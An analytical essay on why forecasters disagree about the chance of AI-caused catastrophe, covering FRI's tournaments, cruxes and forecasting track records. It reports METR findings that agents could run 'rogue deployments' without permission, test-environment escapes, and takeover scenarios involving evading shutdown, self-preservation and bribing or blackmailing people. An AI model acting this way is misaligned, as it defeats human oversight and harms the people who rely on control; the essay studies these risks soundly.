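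These figures cover the experts in every field, so the shares among AI experts may differ. But both suggest that FRI's experts were more worried than typical specialists, which would have raised their median. Samotsvety's estimate gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, since it fell from 25% to 14% without the members who came from effective altruism. The same proportional drop would take the XPT's AI experts from 3% to about 1.7%, still more than four times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

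The experts on nuclear war put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues report that specialists were more pessimistic in general, and especially about AI in the long run. Part of the gap on AI may therefore come from a general difference between specialists and superforecasters. People who choose to study a danger may start out more worried about it than others, or they may learn things that superforecasters don't know.

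About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the sceptical experts left because the exercise seemed pointless, the remaining experts would be more worried than the original group. One participant who withdrew recalled that it was tedious to reword the same general scepticism to fit slightly different questions. If the worried experts left because they had urgent work to do, the remaining experts would be less worried than the original group.

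The published medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they seem to include forecasts from people who dropped out. If so, dropping out affected the medians mainly because those people stopped revising their forecasts. The AI experts' median halved during the tournament, so early forecasts from experts who dropped out would tend to keep it too high.

The experts who signed up may also have had unusual personalities. Superforecasters are used to spending months on forecasting contests, but for most experts this is a strange thing to do. One commenter on the results suggested that people open to such a project are also more open to the idea that AI could end humanity. FRI could check this by giving participants a personality test.

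### Safety researchers and the people who never joined them

The 2026 summit's 25% estimate is the clearest example of selection, because the organisers invited people for their work on existential risk. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thought the selection was even narrower. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders.

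An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any memos. The memos Kulveit had in mind argued for more work on people using AI to seize power. They could have influenced what attendees said about priorities, but were less relevant to the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

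A broader guest list might not have lowered the median of 25%. Another commenter listed several groups with their own views of the danger, including MIRI, the campaigners at PauseAI and academic machine learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of the groups listed were decently represented. More academics would probably have lowered the median, but more people from MIRI would have raised it, because MIRI staff gave much higher figures than others in Bensinger's survey.

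Selection also affects the groups with low estimates. A superforecaster who came to think that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone might stop forecasting elections to work on AI safety, leaving the less worried superforecasters in the group. Kestin and Soares suggest that something similar could lower machine learning researchers' estimates, because people who think advanced AI would be disastrous may not want to build it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to spend years studying it, so there are few sceptical specialists to survey.

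### Do company leaders have reasons to exaggerate?

A company leader who says AI could destroy humanity also implies that the company's product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Yann LeCun and critics of warnings from Anthropic's staff have made this accusation. A warning could also help a large company by leading to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

But companies also have reasons to play down the danger. Frightening statements can put off customers and encourage strict regulation, which polls suggest would be popular. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

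Surveys of employees don't show that working in industry strongly raises or lowers researchers' estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They might say so to protect their employers, or less worried people might be more willing to work for AI companies. In ESPAI, however, researchers in industry and universities gave the same median estimate. Executives, who have much more money at stake, may differ from these employees.

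Commercial motives can't easily explain the pattern of the leaders' estimates. Hinton and Bengio gave figures within the executives' range, although neither runs an AI company. LeCun gave his estimate of less than 0.01% while he was a senior scientist at Meta, which was investing heavily in AI.

Critics can also too easily dismiss any estimate by pointing to the forecaster's motives. They can call an executive's high estimate marketing and a low one an attempt to avoid regulation. Critics also say that safety researchers exaggerate because their jobs depend on people taking the danger seriously, though most of those researchers could probably earn more by building AI.

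Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Coxon had given up his unvested shares. His former colleague Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an admission unlikely to help promote a company about to go public. Both men were probably sincere, but they had chosen to work at a company whose founders were unusually worried about AI, so their views may not be typical of the industry.

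## What do the groups disagree about?

The most and least worried forecasters agree that AI will probably outperform people at most intellectual work this century. They disagree about how soon it could take control from humans, whether it would have any reason to kill them, and what kind of evidence should settle such questions. The best evidence about these disagreements comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. FRI ran it in April and May 2023, after the two sides had failed to reach agreement in the XPT.

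### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected each of them to put the chance above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, the size of the gap between the two groups is weak evidence about any wider group.

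Some readers of the XPT results suspected that superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments for worrying about AI. This time the sceptics read a long series of essays presenting those arguments and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Sceptics and concerned participants also met in pairs for about 35 moderated video calls, and FRI asked them to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

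| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

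Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists mostly matched. However, one commenter on FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of their opponents' arguments left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival would require many things to go right. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after spending 1,000 hours on the subject.

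### Disasters that the question left out

FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

This definition leaves out many disasters that people usually call existential. If AI systems seized power, ran a booming economy and left a billion people alive with no say in anything, FRI's question would resolve as "no". One critic thought only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes AI might cause would meet the definition. FRI had wanted a broader definition but struggled to write criteria for judging whether such a disaster had happened.

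As a check, FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The concerned group's estimate was 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, so some of the sceptics' doubt was about whether AI could reach the last survivors, but the groups still disagreed widely. The question didn't cover takeovers that kill few people, where the groups might have been closer or further apart.

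### How much is a crux worth?

FRI wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, so that people could learn something long before 2100. Participants and staff proposed about 250, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and what probability they would give to catastrophe if the event happened. FRI then calculated the probability they should give if it didn't happen, since the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to their present estimate.

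A crux is worth more if it could change someone's mind a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. An event that would terrify everyone but almost certainly won't happen is worth little by this measure.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through an example with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. The question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

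| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weigh the last two rows, FRI needed a single probability that the answer would be yes. It took the geometric mean of the two participants' odds, as Samotsvety did for its forecasts, and got 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

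0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So the answer should bring Blake and Yael about one percentage point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, which leaves a gap of 21.48 points. Their figure seems to be larger because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They can expect the gap to narrow only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. That expectation depends on giving some weight to Blake's forecast. If Yael's 31.5% were the right probability, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction.

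The same rule limits how much the sceptics can expect any crux to change their estimates. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1%.

### The strongest cruxes

The METR question was the best for reducing disagreement, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The table shows it with four others that ranked highly for one group or the other. The last two columns give the median chance of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

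| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned, if yes / no | Sceptics, if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
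| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of good new evidence. Only the concerned group would respond to the alignment researchers, and it would probably become more worried, so learning whether those researchers had changed their minds should widen the gap by about 10% for the median pair.

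Members of the concerned group also disagreed with each other about the METR question. Some said such a finding would make them more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others said they would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, or the US government would require testing before AI systems are released, made no difference to the risk estimate of the median member of either group. The groups did disagree sharply about explosive growth, in which the world economy expands by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave it a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference.

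These conditional estimates are unstable. FRI asked the concerned group how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, and 17% after about an hour on a more detailed version of the question. FRI also didn't ask how people's views would change if several cruxes were resolved in the same direction, so all the evidence by 2030 could close much more of the gap than the 5% expected from the best single question.

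### What has happened to the cruxes since 2023?

The deadline for resolving most of the cruxes is 2030, and FRI doesn't seem to have resolved any yet. The evidence on several already favors one answer.

The answer to the METR question is moving towards "yes". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. That falls short of the crux, which requires models that can evade being switched off. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes improvement in some of the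 abilities that AI would need to escape human control. With four years left, the sceptics' 1% chance of a "yes" looks much too low. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's forecast implies that the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%.

The answer to the question about the five alignment researchers looks more likely to be "no". The five are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano seems to have become more worried since 2023, and Soares still warns of extinction, so a "yes" would probably require Nanda, Ngo and Shah all to halve their estimates.

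Another crux was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. AI systems have now produced hundreds of new mathematical results, so on any ordinary reading it has happened. Neither group had expected this to change the risk of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median estimate of that risk was 0.12% if AI solved new problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was slightly lower if it did.

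For a fourth crux, FRI asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power, such as by hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. This may have partly happened. The escapes from test environments disclosed in the summer of 2026 may count as seeking power, but stopping a test run may not count as disabling the system.

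### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of at least one such disaster | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
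| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30%, which can happen because they are medians. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting the year 3000, and two people who both answer 30% may have different disasters in mind. Still, the answers show that the sceptics didn't think AI was safe. Several called their estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that even a 1% risk would be high.

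Much of the disagreement about the risk before 2100 is about how long AI will take to become the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date for this was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The sceptics expected centuries between those two events because some important tasks might still need people, robots might improve more slowly than software, and companies usually take longer than expected to adopt new technology. Governments or firms might also decide not to use very powerful AI widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that AI wouldn't need robots if it could act through computers, or through people it had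 bribed or blackmailed. They also expected human-level AI to speed up the development of its successors.

Superforecasters and experts now have similar views on the pace of AI progress, but this doesn't settle what AI systems would try to do. The concerned group and the sceptics differed most on whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance by 2100 and the sceptics 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, their estimates were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference.

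The sceptics argued that very few of the goals an AI system might have would require killing everyone, and that a system trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to exterminate them. The concerned group thought that people would be in the way of almost any ambitious goal, both as rivals for resources and as a threat. Blake's comparison is weak on the question of threat, because cockroaches can't stop people the way people could stop an AI by switching it off.

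### What should count as evidence?

Behind these disagreements is a more general one about where to start. The sceptics start from how the world has usually changed. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and many confident predictions that a new technology would soon transform or wreck society have failed, although the people who made them often had plausible arguments. For AI to cause extinction by 2100, someone would have to build a vastly more capable system, it would have to acquire dangerous goals, people would have to miss or mishandle the warnings, and the system would have to reach every survivor. An argument with that many steps can fail at any of them, and nobody has been able to test most of them. If there were six steps and each had a one-in-three chance, the probability of extinction would be:

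(1/3)^6 ≈ 0.14%

That is close to the sceptics' median. On this view, people who predict a break with all of history should provide strong evidence, such as AI systems that seek power in the real world.

The concerned group's starting point is that humanity has never faced anything more capable than itself, so its long survival says little about what would happen if it did. A closer precedent is the arrival of humans on most continents, after which many of the large mammals there died out. Companies are now trying to build systems that could overpower humanity, and they don't know how to control what goals those systems will have. It is therefore survival that needs a long chain of successes. Researchers have to find a reliable method of control, every leading developer has to use it despite the pressure to move fast, and it has to keep working as the systems improve. If each of these had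 a 93% chance, the probability of disaster would be:

1 − 0.93^3 ≈ 20%

That matches the concerned group's median. Someone who accepts this argument also has a reason not to wait for an unmistakable demonstration, because the first one could be the disaster.

Both calculations are only illustrations, and both wrongly treat the steps as independent. If an AI system had dangerous goals and hid them well, people would be more likely to miss the warnings, so multiplying separate probabilities underestimates the chance of extinction. Similarly, researchers who had found a reliable method of control would probably find it easier to keep it working, so the second calculation underestimates the chance of survival. Correcting both mistakes would bring the estimates closer together, but by an unknown amount.

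The historical precedents are weak evidence too. Any species that looks back will find that it has survived so far, however lucky it was. Past extinctions caused by humans also differ from the AI case, because people design, train and test AI systems, while mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

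It isn't clear whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader warned that if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whatever their preference. A third agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The third reader added that the argument had barely changed the views of a group of smart people with good forecasting records, and counted this heavily against it. That is a fair point, though FRI had picked these sceptics from among people who were still unpersuaded after the XPT.

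Some evidence suggests a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that XPT participants who gave high estimates for one danger, such as nuclear war, tended to give high estimates for the others. He suspects that people who worry about AI also tend to think the world came close to nuclear disaster during the Cold War, but FRI had not yet tested this. The pattern could also arise because the dangers are linked. For example, someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build should give higher estimates for both.

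### Would sceptics worry more if they knew more?

Machine learning researchers are divided in a similar way. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that someone could always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

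These two tendencies overlap. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Experts who knew fewer concepts from AI safety were less worried. One of these concepts was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or only heard the name. Those less familiar with it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only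 −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. He tested this by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past that part of the survey, or about 22 for each text.

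FRI's project was a much longer test, and its sceptics barely changed their estimates either. But most of them were superforecasters who had already spent months on such questions in the XPT. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might change their estimate more.

The correlation could also arise because worried people learn the concepts. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of Field's sample, need these terms for their work. They disagreed far more strongly than the academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated. A rough calculation suggests that if they knew instrumental convergence well and most other people barely knew it, they could produce a correlation of about −0.23 by themselves, even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else. Sceptics may never learn the terms, just as people who think astrology is nonsense seldom learn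 its vocabulary and usually wouldn't change their minds if they did.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the evidence for the second is better. Field's survey had a response rate of only about 10%, and he found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. The correlation among AI experts in general could therefore be stronger or weaker than the one he measured.

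## Has any group forecast AI better than the others?

The XPT's domain experts predicted four AI results more accurately than its superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated progress. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with good short-run records were about as worried about extinction as the rest. No group has a clear lead in more recent forecasts.

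### What the XPT's participants got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring of them on 2 September. The biggest surprises were about AI. Participants had forecast the scores AI would reach on three tests: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They had also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

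| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but not well. They gave an average probability of about 25% to four outcomes that all occurred.

Specialists in climate technology also expected faster change than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress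 quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

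However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the rule that continued the trend.

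### How much should the olympiad result count?

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's mind. They multiply their initial odds on one view over another by the ratio of the result's probability under the first view to its probability under the second.

Suppose she thought in 2022 that the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress, which makes the odds 1 to 1. The experts gave the olympiad result 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so her new odds in favour of the experts are:

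1 × 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7

Odds of 3.7 to 1 are a probability of 3.7 / 4.7, or about 79%. If she had started out trusting the superforecasters four times as much as the experts, the same result would raise her trust in the experts from 20% to about 48%, so she would still lean very slightly towards the superforecasters.

The ratios for the four results can't be multiplied together, because the results weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised performance on all of them. Multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, or more than 98%, in favour of the experts. To see the problem, suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that all four results will happen if progress is rapid and none will if it isn't. She gives each result 20%, and she also gives 20% to all four happening together. Multiplying her four answers would give 0.16%, which is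 125 times smaller than the probability she gave.

If all four results reflected a single surprise, the evidence for the experts would be no stronger than the 3.7 to 1 from the olympiad. The true figure is between that and 65 to 1, and probably much closer to 3.7 to 1, because all four tests measure how well AI handles text and mathematics.

The 79% also applies only to views about what AI can do. Someone could have forecast the gold medal perfectly and still be wrong about whether AI systems would want to kill people, or could reach the last survivors. Suppose a superforecaster gave rapid progress a 10% chance in 2022, and put extinction by 2100 at 1% if progress was rapid and 0.3% if it wasn't. Her overall estimate would have been:

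0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.37%

Once she is certain that AI progress is rapid, her estimate should rise to 1%. Even after fully correcting a serious mistake about progress, she would be at only a third of the experts' 3%.

### Accuracy and worry were unrelated

FRI tested whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. It divided the XPT's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the quarters' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

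On the questions with known answers, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, so sceptics can't argue that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate came from better forecasters. Worried experts also can't argue that the best forecasters in the tournament shared their fears.

The finding also weakens an argument for very low estimates. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than their groups did, but those who best predicted actual events showed no such pattern.

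There could still be a link that the XPT was too small to find. Participants differed little in accuracy, and with only 38 questions, much of each person's score was luck. Most of the questions were also not about AI, and accuracy on a topic like the price of hydrogen may reveal little about how well a person judges AI.

### How did worried forecasters do?

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tested an unusually worried group in its survey for 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the organisers. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, whereas 38% of ESPAI's respondents gave 10% or more. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected human-level AI by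 2030.

| Subject | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
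| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were about right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. Two rows have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, which made the task easier for later respondents. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was well below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and slightly above it among those who answered afterwards.

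They also judged their own uncertainty about the tests reasonably well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and across the five tests these ranges contained it about 81% of the time. For revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time.

Forecasts of AI's dangers had mixed results. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously. Both changes happened. Respondents gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI cites another study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated this kind of help. The rating changes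 depended on how OpenAI judged its own models, so they are weaker evidence than a test score.

In this survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the tests as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly higher, but a difference that small could be chance. The results show that people who expect human-level AI soon, and fear it, can make sensible forecasts about the coming year. They don't show that worried people forecast better than others, because the survey had no separate group of sceptics or superforecasters.

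The survey's co-organiser, the AI Futures Project, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to disaster within a few years. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but the list covers only staff who agreed to share their names, and people who did badly had less reason to agree. Each of the three did worst on a question where he overestimated progress.

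### How long a task can AI finish?

LEAP's panel has forecast METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. An AI system with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in much less time than that.

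In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

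METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is probably a 50% horizon, which is longer than an 80% one, so it can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts. But METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from 3.1 hours in May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times what superforecasters expected.

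On that calculation, all three groups' forecasts were much too low, and the experts and superforecasters were equally wrong. LEAP's members had also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The same growth rate would put that in the autumn of 2026, so the superforecasters' median of 2028 would be closer than the experts' 2030 or the public's 2037. In the XPT, the experts had been closer. However, both LEAP comparisons rely on a growth rate rather than a measurement, and METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It has since added longer ones.

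People who specialise in forecasting AI have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low, although the true figure for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

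Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had the opposite experience a year earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, possibly including a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Success on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. From that data he estimated real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times too long. Part of this gap arises because METR times testers who come to each task with little background, and they take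 longer than an employee who knows the project.

METR's newer tests support Naam's broader point that AI does worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So someone who forecasts test scores well may still be wrong about how soon AI could run a company or a laboratory, and most accounts of how AI could take over depend more on that than on test scores.

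### Researchers' milestones and executives' promises

Machine learning researchers have the longest record, because AI Impacts has asked them since 2016 when AI will reach particular milestones. The survey team combined their answers into one forecast for each milestone, the year by which researchers gave AI an even chance of reaching it. If such forecasts are good, AI should reach about half the milestones before the forecast year and about half after it.

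In 2016 the researchers underestimated AI's progress with text and mathematics but overestimated its progress with physical work. They expected that by 2024 AI would translate most text as well as an untrained bilingual person, and that by 2026 it would write a high-school history essay good enough to get a high grade. Language models could do both by 2023. The researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. AI's new mathematical results show that it has already passed that level, more than twenty years early. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but none could.

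In 2023, machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can already do both. AI Impacts didn't put these questions to superforecasters, so the answers can't show which group forecasts better.

Company leaders look worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Hinton's much older prediction that AI would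 make radiologists obsolete.

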